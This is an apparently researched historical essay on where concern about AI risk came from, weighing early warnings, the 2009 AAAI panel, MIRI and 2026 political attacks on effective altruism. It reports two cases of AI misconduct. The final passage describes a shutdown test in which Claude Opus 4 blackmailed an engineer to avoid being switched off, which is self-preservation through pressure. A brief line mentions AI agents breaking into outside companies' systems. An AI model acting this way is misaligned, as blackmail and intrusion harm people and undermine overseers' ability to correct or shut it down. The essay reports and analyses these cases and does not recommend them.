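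It would also help to know which scientists heard the case for concern and rejected it. Suppose each eminent scientist judges the case independently, accepting it with probability 0.6 if it is sound and 0.3 if it isn't. Five acceptances are then 2⁵, or 32, times as likely if the case is sound. But if five others heard the same case and rejected it, the ratio falls to 32 × (0.4/0.7)⁵, or about 2. These probabilities are only illustrative, but the published record is missing the rejections: advisory boards list the people who agreed to join, and nobody has published a list of the people Tallinn failed to persuade.

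### What each of them believed, and when

The dates are the earliest for which there is good evidence.

| Person | Claims held | Known contact with the network by then |
|---|---|---|
| Rees | 2003: machines may exceed human intelligence, as a speculative possibility. 2012: research could help, on technological risks in general | None known in 2003; Tallinn by 2012 |
| Price | 2013: all five, with loss of control and the end of humanity as possibilities | Tallinn from 2011 |
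| Hawking | 2001: machines may exceed human intelligence and take over. 2014: this could end humanity, and research could help | None known in 2001; on CSER's board by May 2014 |
| Tegmark | 2014: all except a specific reason to expect it. 2015: that too, in the research-priorities paper | Bostrom from 2005; spoke at the Summit in 2011 |
| Wilczek | 2014: all except a specific reason to expect it | Tegmark; adviser to the Future of Life Institute |

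## Why most early warnings left no research programme

In 2015 researchers asked the Future of Life Institute for nearly $100 million, about ten times what Elon Musk had given it to distribute, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). No comparable demand for research funding followed Wiener's 1960 warning or most of the warnings after it.

### What became of five early warnings

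Hardly anyone took up Wiener's question of how to give a machine the right purpose, even though he was famous and had founded cybernetics. In 1947 he publicly refused to do any more work that might help the military, which paid for much of American computing research. Researchers in cybernetics later scattered into control engineering, biology and management. Philosophers of computer ethics came to regard Wiener as their founder, but they mostly studied how people use computers.

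Good wrote in 1970 that he hoped people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards by 1980, as lukeprog records. He published this in a journal of environmental studies, where few AI researchers were likely to see it. He worked as a statistician. Nobody is known to have founded the association he asked for.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was disturbed that people confided in ELIZA, a program he had written to imitate a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should never do some jobs, such as a judge's, even if they could. He also questioned research on speech recognition, because governments might use it to monitor telephone calls. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, titled his review of the book "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum found allies in Computer Professionals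 for Social Responsibility, which began by opposing the use of computers in nuclear war. In 1988 it gave him an award named after Wiener, but it was a campaign group and closed in 2013.

Employers in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China funded de Garis's research for much of his career, but they paid him to build artificial brains. He wanted a public debate about the danger rather than a laboratory to study it.

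Joy was rich and well connected, and his essay reached far more people than anything by Good. The year after he joined Kleiner Perkins, the firm announced a $200 million fund for defences against pandemics and biological attacks. The fund addressed his worries about disease, but not those about AI.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The leaders of the AI profession took up the subject in 2008, when Horvitz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The society, under an earlier name, had held the machine ethics symposium three years before. Horvitz commissioned a one-year study of AI's long-term effects and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

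Under the terms of reference published by AAAI, the panel was to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The terms cited Good and Vinge as sources of the idea. Neither the terms nor the panel's report mentions Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the Singularity Institute, so the panel seems to have learned of the argument from older writers.

The AAAI panel had 25 members, nearly all of them well-known AI researchers. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published *Moral Machines*, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from machine ethics had attended. AAAI's leaders had not invited anyone who worked in that field, although AAAI had already given it a venue.

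After months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, liked the symbolism of the venue but played down the comparison. The biologists had recently suspended some experiments because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

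The panel worked in three groups:

- The group on pace, concerns and control, under David McAllester, reviewed fears about the long term. It was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. It still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".
- The group under Milind Tambe had the title "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but its part of the report seems to be the one on shorter-term challenges. It recommended work on privacy, on machines that explain their reasoning, and on handing control back and forth between machines and people. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims.
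- The group on ethical and legal questions, under David Waltz, asked who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage. It also discussed machines that appear to have feelings.

Horvitz and Selman reported that the first group wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable, but they did not include the reasons in their report. A reader convinced by Good's argument would have learned that 25 experts disagreed with it, but not which step they thought was wrong.

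The panel clearly accepted only the last of the five claims, that research could reduce unexpected behaviour, and only in a modest form. It was also too sceptical to be a good example of people arriving at concern independently, however independent its members were.

Eight panel members, including the two chairs, were due to present the findings at an hour-long session in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009), the main international AI conference. The chairs published an interim report that August. Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted it in *Singularity Hypotheses*, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, and there is no sign that a final report appeared.

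In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel saw a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. He wrote that many researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Earlier, Stanley, the robot car that won a desert race in 2005, had driven more or less "blind". Selman also listed "Friendly AI by design" as a promising direction and credited it to Russell, although the phrase was Yudkowsky's.

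### The hundred-year study

Horvitz thought the panel had raised too many questions for one study. He looked for a host that would last, settled on a university, and took the idea to Stanford early in 2014 (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). Stanford accepted in June. The study, or AI100, started in December and published its first report in September 2016 (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*). Horvitz and his wife paid for it, and he promised in his slides that the endowment would support it for as long as Stanford exists (Horvitz, 2016, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*).

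In 2014, Horvitz suggested 18 topics, including loss of control. He asked how a dangerous superintelligence might come about and what research would help prevent it. But he expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would remain a bigger problem than the concerns people had raised. He also treated anxiety about loss of control as a problem in itself. He asked whether it might slow down valuable research, and wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

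AI100 has continued under other leaders. Barbara Grosz chaired its first standing committee and Peter Stone its first study panel, and AI100 names Sheila McIlraith as the current chair. All three had sat on Horvitz's panel. The AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI, also began within AI100, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, announced the third report in November 2026. Smith lists among its main points that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that cybersecurity has become a major area of risk. The 2009 panel had anticipated the second point better than the first. AI100 has lasted as an institution, but it mostly assesses the field every five years. It is not a research programme on how to keep control of a machine,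 because it does not employ a staff of researchers to work on that problem.

### Russell's diagnosis in 2014

Russell told GiveWell in February 2014 that the panel's main conclusion had been that such technology was too far off to matter yet. That is a little unfair, since the chairs had also reported a wish for more research, but it is close to what Selman remembered. Russell then explained why so few AI researchers worked on long-term risks:

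- They had no technical framework for studying the question rigorously. He thought this was the main obstacle.
- The subject had an air of science fiction.
- Researchers were defensive. They had invested their careers in AI's benefits, and some took talk of danger as an attack by people who disliked technology.
- Time spent on abstract risks was time away from projects that mattered sooner.
- The field was large but fragmented, and no single international body set standards for it.

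McCarthy's review of Weizenbaum suggests that the defensiveness had existed for nearly forty years by then. The panel's plan to reassure the public is also consistent with that defensiveness. Russell thought his colleagues had misjudged their own interests, because society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe.

Russell's diagnosis better explains why professors stayed away than why nobody else started a programme. Joy did not need a grant committee's approval, and the Singularity Institute did without it for years. Russell also thought that government agencies were unlikely to pay for such research before a framework existed, so the people creating that framework would need support from elsewhere.

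### Five explanations and the cases that break them

The table compares nine efforts on four things that a research programme might need.

| Effort | A problem to work on | A remedy that needs researchers | Lasting money for the concern | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Not in a usable form | Yes | None known | A field, but few on this question |
| Good | Not in a usable form | Yes | None known | None known |
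| Weizenbaum | No | No | None known | Campaigners |
| De Garis | No | No | Only for building brains | None known |
| Joy | No | Little | None known for AI | None known |
| AAAI panel | Partly: verification | Yes | From 2014 | Yes, for assessment |
| Machine ethics | Yes | Yes | Academic posts | A small field |
| Weapons campaign | Partly: definitions and law | Mostly lawyers and diplomats | Charities | Yes |
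| Singularity Institute | Mainly from 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI may have been too weak for most researchers to feel much urgency about its risks. Selman's account and the timing of Russell's own conviction both support this explanation. But people's expectations matter more here than what machines could do, and in the 1960s expectations were high. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, yet nobody set up a programme on controlling them. Weak AI also did not stop a few determined people from working on the subject, since the Singularity Institute started when programs could barely recognise a face.

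Russell's explanation, that there was no problem a researcher could work on, fits the cases of Good and Joy well. But having such a problem is not enough for a field to grow large. Machine ethics researchers had programs to build, conferences and journals, yet their field stayed small. The explanation also leaves out that researchers lacked a problem to work on partly because nobody had looked for one. Russell had been working on how to infer goals from behaviour since the late 1990s, but he applied this work to the control of AI only many years later. When Musk's funding became available, hundreds of groups quickly proposed projects, though some may only have relabelled work they were already doing.

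Calls for abstention don't fully explain why most early warnings left no research programme, because Wiener and Good did not ask for abstention and left no programme either. Joy and Weizenbaum mainly wanted people not to build certain things, which does not in itself give researchers any work. But negotiating a ban takes people, as the weapons campaign shows, and enforcing one may take scientists. In the 1960s the US government paid for a worldwide network of seismographs, because enforcing a ban on nuclear tests required telling explosions from earthquakes. Joy's inspectors would have needed comparable research, and he doesn't seem to have found anyone to do it.

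A patient donor clearly helps, but the money has to be given for the right purpose, as de Garis's career shows. Horvitz's endowment has supported assessments of AI more than attempts to control it. Joy probably could have found money for AI safety if he had wanted it.

The remaining explanation is the lack of a community from which to recruit successors. De Garis and Good each worked on this question almost alone. Wiener complicates this explanation because he had a whole field of colleagues, yet few of them made his warning their main work. A community helps only if its members see the problem as their own. LessWrong's readers did, partly because Yudkowsky had spent years writing for them.

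None of these explanations works alone. The most plausible account combines the second with the last two. Donors and a community can keep people working on a subject before it has a well-defined problem, and those people may eventually find one. Nine cases are far too few to prove this, and only one shows the whole sequence.

### How the Singularity Institute lasted

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, then the executive director of what was now MIRI, discussed its strategy with three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky opened by admitting that the three of them often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he didn't really know what the strategy was.

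In the transcript MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem, so "our mission: just go do it". He wanted to find people who could work through the theory, to raise enough money to pay them, and to hold research workshops. He had little hope of handing a finished safety technique to someone else's project thirty years later. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start.

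Muehlhauser explained that he had turned to technical research only at the beginning of 2013. For most of its history the institute had also been busy with strategy, building a community and teaching people to reason better. Other groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute, now did those jobs. He gave several reasons for the change:

- He thought nobody else would make technical progress.
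- He expected to learn things about strategy by trying to design a safe system that he could not learn from an armchair.
- Technical problems attracted stronger thinkers.
- Academics took more interest in technical results. Paul Christiano, for example, had just presented work at Harvard that came out of a workshop in November 2012.

The institute had existed for about twelve years before it made technical research its main work. An academic department would have struggled to survive that long without focusing on research. The institute did not need papers to keep its donors, who cared about the problem, and it recruited through blogs.

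Even then, its visitors were not convinced it had found the right problems. Steinhardt doubted that most AI researchers considered a machine's reasoning about itself an important problem, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also doubted that engineers must design safety in from the start, and thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it.

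Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build with statistical learning. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put one inside a Friendly AI, as long as it only formed beliefs and did not decide how the machine should act or change itself. They therefore agreed on more than their tone suggests. But a new student could not have learned from this conversation which problem to solve first, so Russell's complaint about a missing framework, made four months later, already applied to MIRI.

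MIRI was also small. Yudkowsky named three people who handled its administration and workshops. Its revenue for 2014 was $1,237,557, according to GiveWell, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. Musk's gift was about eight times MIRI's annual revenue. A few rich supporters could sustain an organisation of that size, regardless of what computer science departments thought of it. Karnofsky, who had criticised MIRI, later led Open Philanthropy, which became one of its funders.

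### Luck, and work under other names

One objection is that the institute's survival shows only that it found donors. Tallinn, one of those donors, came across Yudkowsky's writing partly by chance. If each of the nine efforts in the table had a one-in-ten chance of finding a patient donor, whatever the quality of its ideas, luck would produce about one survivor on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent.

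Luck doesn't fully explain the institute's survival. Tallinn checked the argument before he gave money, and the institute sought donors, whereas Good and de Garis apparently did not. But neither fact makes Yudkowsky's argument better than Wiener's. Survival is evidence of persistence and fundraising, and it also affects who gets the credit, because lasting organisations keep archives, train the next generation and write the histories.

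The other objection is that the table leaves out programmes that did similar work under different names. Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have tried to prove that programs meet their specifications. Nancy Leveson and other engineers developed software safety in the 1980s. In the same decade, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, partly because of faulty software. Russell told GiveWell about a US Air Force programme to test and verify autonomous systems, though he expected it to focus on the next generation of military craft and weapons.

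Muehlhauser made the same connection when he compared MIRI's aim to autopilot software, which engineers design for safety from the beginning. Yudkowsky accepted the comparison as a starting point but thought his problem was harder, because an autopilot does not rewrite itself and a superintelligence would act in conditions unlike any its builders had tested it in.

That difference justifies leaving software safety out of a count of programmes on superintelligence, but it would be wrong to say that nobody followed up Wiener's concerns. Leveson argued that most serious accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than programmers' mistakes, which is very close to Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. Engineers had been paid to work on this problem, and had journals to publish in, for about thirty years before Musk's gift.

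## What the cases do to single-origin accounts

The table below compares the cases on the five claims, each shortened to one word: overtake (machines may exceed human intelligence), control (people could lose it), extinction (this could end humanity), reason (there is a specific reason to expect it) and research (work started now could help).

The last two columns give the verdicts. "By date" means the person stated the claim before the network, defined that way, existed. "No sign" means nobody has found any influence. "Unproven" means some contact or reading came before the claim, so influence is possible. "No" means the person took the claim, or much of the case for it, from people in the network.

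| Case | Claims held | Earliest date | Contact documented by then | Independent of the narrow network? | Independent of the broad network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis | Overtake, control, extinction, reason | 1989 to 1990 | None known | By date | No sign |
| Warwick | Overtake, control | 1997 | None known | By date | No sign |
| Joy | Overtake, control, extinction, reason | March 2000 | Foresight conference in 1989; Kurzweil in 1998 | By date | No |
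| Hibbard | Overtake, control, reason, research | 2001 | None direct, but he cited Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy | No sign | No |
| Machine ethicists | Research; control, in a limited form | 1987; 2000 | None known | By date for research; no sign for control | No sign |
| Veruggio | Research; control, in a limited form | 2004; 2006 | Had read Hall of the Foresight Institute by 2005 | No sign | No sign for research; unproven for control |
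| Sharkey and Sparrow | Control, over killing only | 2007 | None known | No sign | No sign |
| AAAI panel | Research, in a modest form | 2009 | None known | No sign | No sign |
| Russell, early | Overtake; control, as an open question | 1994 to 1995 | None known | By date | No sign |
| Russell, later | Extinction, reason; research | 2009; 2014 | Had read Yudkowsky and Omohundro by 2009 | Unproven | Unproven |
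| Legg | Overtake, research; control, reason; extinction | 2008; 2009; 2011 | Goertzel from about 2000; wrote about Friendly AI in 2006 | Unproven | Unproven |
| Hassabis | Overtake; control, extinction | 2010; 2012 | Legg from 2009; the Summit in 2010 | Unproven | Unproven |
| Suleyman | Overtake; perhaps control | 2010; 2014 | Legg from 2010 | Unproven | Unproven |
| Rees | Overtake, as speculation | 2003 | None known, but he discussed Kurzweil and Vinge | No sign | Unproven |
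| Hawking, early | Overtake, control | 2001 | None known | No sign | No sign |
| Price | All five | 2013 | Tallinn from 2011 | No | No |
| Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek | Extinction, research | 2014 | Ties to institutes that Tallinn co-founded | Unproven | Unproven |

De Garis and Joy both wrote that AI could end humanity, and explained why, before the Singularity Institute existed. If the network includes Kurzweil and the Foresight Institute, only de Garis remains as an independent case, and he had probably come across Good's argument. Nobody in the table is known to have held all five claims before contact with the network. Most of the other favourable verdicts are for smaller claims, such as Sharkey's complaint that armies were handing decisions about killing to stupid machines.

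### What "it all came from them" can mean

Someone who says that the concern came from the network may mean any of five things:

- The network stated the danger first.
- It supplied the specific arguments.
- It persuaded the people who later raised the alarm.
- It built the institutions.
- Without it, the concern would not have spread.

The claim that the rationalist and effective-altruist network was the first to worry about AI risk is false, however broadly the network is defined. Wiener and Good published their concerns decades before 1986, when the oldest group in the broad network began. Some journalists still start the story in 2000, with the founding of Yudkowsky's institute. *Fim da humanidade?*, a Brazilian article published by Exame in September 2026, traces this line of thought to that founding, and Xataka's *20 años anticipando el Apocalipsis* finds its first traces there. Yet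 both articles report that the institute changed direction only later, so even by their accounts it was not founded to warn about AI.

Good did not think he was first either. He found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) remarked that he had only ever seen people cite the paragraph of Good's paper that contains this line.

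The network can claim some of the arguments as its own, but Wiener, Good and Moravec had already published others. People in the broad network added the argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, and they worked out in much more detail how a well-meant goal could go wrong. People who work on AI safety also borrow from other fields. Navaie, for instance, bases proposed standards of evidence for AI safety largely on those in aviation, nuclear regulation and medical devices.

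The network's influence on the later figures has to be judged person by person. Yudkowsky's posts convinced Tallinn, and Tallinn got Price interested. Russell's route was mixed, and there is no sign that anyone from the network persuaded de Garis, Warwick or Sharkey. The Standard's October 2026 explainer *Effective Altruism* attributes much of effective altruists' focus on AI to the rationalists around Yudkowsky, so a history that begins with effective altruism starts too late even for the network's own members.

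The claim about institutions is the strongest of the five. Tallinn co-founded the centre in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy paid to start Russell's centre at Berkeley. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. The exceptions are the machine ethicists' conferences, the committee for robot arms control and Horvitz's hundred-year study, and none of them has staff working on controlling a superintelligence.

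The remaining claim is about what would have happened without the network. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective-altruist conference, made a strong version of it. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes him as saying that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

Earlier warnings did not start a research programme, which supports Brandes up to a point. However, the AAAI panel took up the subject from Good and Vinge, apparently without any help from Yudkowsky. By 2026 AI agents had also broken into outside companies' systems, which gave people new reasons to worry. It seems likely that without the network far fewer people would have worked on the problem before 2015, but much less likely that nobody would be worried by now.

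### The argument that nobody needed a founder

One argument uses the independent cases to deny that Yudkowsky or Bostrom mattered much:

1. Several people came to worry about AI without getting the worry from the network.
2. When several people reach an idea separately, the idea was in the air: the necessary knowledge was available, and enough people were thinking about the subject.
3. When an idea is in the air, somebody will state it and others will take it up, whoever happens to come first.
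4. So the concern would have spread without the network.

The first premise is weaker than it sounds because "worry about AI" covers so many different fears. De Garis mainly feared a war between people, Warwick feared enslavement, and Joy's best-known argument was about germs and nanotechnology. If the idea is defined loosely enough that all three found it, then cinema audiences had found it too.

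Critics may also object that Joy, Hibbard and perhaps de Garis drew on common sources. Shared books make their agreement weaker evidence that the belief is true, but they are good evidence that the idea was available, and the second premise requires only that. But the books may then have played the role of a founder. If Joy needed Moravec and Kurzweil, his case shows that he could become concerned about AI risk without Yudkowsky, but leaves open whether he could have done so without anyone's influence.

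The availability of an idea also doesn't make it likely to catch on. AI researchers had been able to read Good's paper since 1966, but most did not become alarmed. The AAAI panel's reviewers studied the argument and stayed sceptical. A list of people who became concerned independently leaves out everyone who had access to the same books and did not become concerned.

The third premise is the weakest, because a person can state an idea without getting others to work on it, as de Garis and Good did. The argument therefore shows that people could have the worry without the network, but not that they would have built a field around it.

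### The argument from ties

The opposite argument starts from the same people and notices how many of them knew somebody in the network:

1. Nearly every prominent person who warned about superintelligence between 2012 and 2015 had ties to the network.
2. People who have ties to a group and share its views usually got those views from the group.
3. So nearly all of them got their concern from the network, which is its real source.

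The first premise is roughly true for those years, but it depends on the choice of period, which leaves out Warwick and Joy because they gave their warnings earlier. The premise also becomes true by definition if the network is taken to include everyone who believes in superintelligence, as it could be under the TESCREAL label.

The second premise is mistaken because a person's contact with the network does not show that the network caused their views. Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research and publicly rejected its main argument. Brooks spoke at a Summit and remained a sceptic. Some ties formed after the belief they are supposed to explain. Legg won his prize for a thesis he had already written, Russell was convinced three years before Open Philanthropy funded his centre, and Hawking joined an advisory board long after he had told a German magazine that computers might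 take over.

The network also went looking for people who were already worried, so counting ties is nearly useless for finding out where their concern came from. Suppose 20 well-known scientists worry about AI, the network invites all of them onto its boards and panels, and 18 accept. Then 90 per cent of the worried scientists have ties to the network, whether it had persuaded all 20 of them or none.

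Influence is easier to judge with a record of someone's work before and after contact with the network. Price had written about time and other philosophical subjects, shared a taxi with Tallinn, and then wrote about catastrophic risk. That is good evidence of influence, and Price confirmed it himself. Russell asked a question in 1995 and gave specific answers in 2009. He read some Yudkowsky and Omohundro in between, so they plausibly influenced his answers but not his question. There is no such record for Wilczek, and his place on an advisory board doesn't show whether the network influenced him.

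### Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made one of the largest claims for Yudkowsky's influence. He wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

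Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting people to build AGI, not with making them afraid of it. The two could easily go together, since the power that makes AGI frightening also makes it tempting to build.

The tweet was probably also a dig. In Smoking Robot's reading, Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for the coming end of humanity two months earlier, and the tweet was Altman's reply. Telling a man who dreads AGI that he has done the most to bring it about is a fairly sharp joke, so "more than anyone else" shouldn't be taken as a measure of Yudkowsky's influence.

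Altman's remark about OpenAI is more specific, and as a co-founder he was in a position to know. But he didn't explain what part Yudkowsky played. Yudkowsky may have convinced some of the founders that AI was dangerous. Or he may have mattered because he helped DeepMind find funding, and OpenAI's founders then wanted a competitor to DeepMind. In that case he could have been critical to the decision to start OpenAI without changing anyone's mind about the danger.

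*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey 2025) gives some support to both. Hagey credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and connecting the company with Thiel, and she describes Thiel and Altman discussing DeepMind's progress.

In 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post quoted by NonZero Newsletter that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had less reason then to exaggerate the danger for a company's benefit, but he could easily have got the worry from the network.

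Other writers have since used the tweet in ways Altman may not have intended. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, cites "critical in the decision" among the reasons not to ignore Yudkowsky's warnings of catastrophe. But Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build AGI, so his influence on a company that builds it is an odd credential, and it has no bearing on whether he is right.

### One group's ideology?

Critics of the network often present the concern as a symptom of how its members think. The Irish writer Mark O'Connell spent some months about a decade ago listening to worried people in San Francisco, London and Oxford. *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a small, vocal group with Bostrom as its figurehead, and a rationalism that could, at its extreme, become "a kind of madness". His reporting is first-hand, but he chose these people because they were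 well known for their worry about AI, so it can't show how many others elsewhere had the same worry.

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism a dangerous cult and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres recalls being told by a colleague at the Cambridge centre in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil". If someone at the centre, which Tallinn co-founded, could hold that opinion, a job there is poor evidence of a person's ideology.

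Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. This fails to explain who first had the idea for the same reason the other single-origin accounts do, because Good and de Garis wrote before any of today's AI companies existed. It is more plausible as an explanation of why newspapers were full of the story in September 2026, since the heads of the largest AI companies were among those giving the warnings.

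In Washington, the charge changed between 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company wanted rules that would hurt smaller competitors. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* links the dispute to Anthropic's support for a California transparency law and reports that co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing". Sacks was questioning Anthropic's motives and did not yet emphasize where its fears came from.

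In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and Dario Amodei and Altman called for slower development. Officials then attacked the idea's origins. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) records that on 16 September an account linked to the department said the United States would never be an effective altruist country.

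Trump gave a simpler version of the single-origin account in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). He wrote that the people who warn about AI are "the same people" who had warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, argued that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*.

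The fullest statement was a memo by a Trump political adviser that circulated in the White House that month. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, quote its claim that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and report that the memo named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. "Pipeline" fits the network's work of funding and training people, but it can't describe where the worry began, because Joy's essay came out about eleven years before effective altruism had a name.

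*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains why opponents of regulation find the charge useful. They can tie a much wider anxiety to an unpopular group and so discredit it before it leads to legislation. Mocking people who worry about shrimp is easier than answering an argument about control. The tactic had not obviously worked by late September, when a *Politico* poll found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Very few of those people can be effective altruists, though many may have heard the argument from someone who was.

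Sacks also applied the charge to the people who test AI models. In a post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted, he told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that the testing organisation METR was independent, because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". This is a fairer use of origins than the others, because most people have to take an evaluator's results on trust, so its personal and financial ties matter. If Sacks is right about the ties, that is a reason to have somebody else repeat METR's tests, but not to assume that the results are wrong.

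These attacks will make the history harder to write, because they give AI companies a strong reason to deny any link with effective altruism. Curi and Caputo report that Anthropic has been distancing itself from the movement and that Amodei insists he is not a member. He may well be right, but historians who ask today's researchers where their worry came from will probably hear less about Yudkowsky than they would have ten years ago.

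### Why the origin of an idea does not settle its truth

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though researchers in Nazi Germany were among the first to link the two, under a government that disliked tobacco partly for ideological reasons. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* applies the point to AI. It calls much of the popular thinking of effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists ("ERL") absurd and says it is troubling that so many people worried about AI belong to those groups, but adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

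People commit the same fallacy in the other direction when they list Turing and Wiener as forerunners instead of giving an argument. Neither Turing's reputation nor a group's silly opinions about other things settles whether their predictions about machines are right.

Origins do matter when someone's word is the evidence. Coxon's resignation impressed people partly because he seemed to be an insider who had looked at the technology and become frightened. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) writes that he believed this story until his son looked into it. He now argues that Coxon belonged to an organised group of worried people before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, although he grants that the worry seems sincere. Goertzel has opposed such people since 2010, so he isn't a neutral witness, but Talking Points Memo also mentions a newspaper profile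 that says Coxon spent his formative years among London's rationalists.

If that is correct, Coxon's belief that AI could kill everyone is less informative than it looked, because he probably held it before he took the job. His complaint that the companies were behaving irresponsibly is still informative, because he could only have learned how they behaved by working there, though his earlier reading may have influenced how he interpreted what he saw.

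Independent agreement adds evidence only when people accept the same claim on different grounds and would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. If someone fears robots because they saw *The Terminator*, and would fear them whether or not robots were dangerous, their fear is not evidence that robots are dangerous.

The claim that best meets these conditions is the modest one that a machine acting on its own can do serious harm while doing what somebody specified or failed to rule out. Wiener reached it by considering checkers programs, machine ethicists by considering robots that would work unsupervised, and Leveson by studying accidents involving software. Some of their evidence came from machines that already existed.

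There is much less agreement about extinction. De Garis and Bostrom gave nearly opposite reasons for expecting it. Arguments that different are less likely to both be wrong, but neither confirms the other.

Anyone who counts independent believers also has to count independent doubters. Bryson and Kime, Brown and Duguid, and the AAAI panel's sceptics seem to have reached their doubts separately. Nobody has compiled a table of doubters, but it might well be longer than the table of cases above.

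By 2026 people could also test some of the arguments on working systems. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a column against Anthropic's "bizarre, left-wing ideology", Wilcox (2026) mentions a simulated shutdown test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs. He cites this to argue that the company should not lecture others about responsibility. The result is also some evidence for an argument that the broad network had made since 2008, that a machine with a goal may resist being switched off. The scenario was extreme, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Researchers who knew the argument may have been the most likely to think of such a test, but anyone who distrusts them can run it again.
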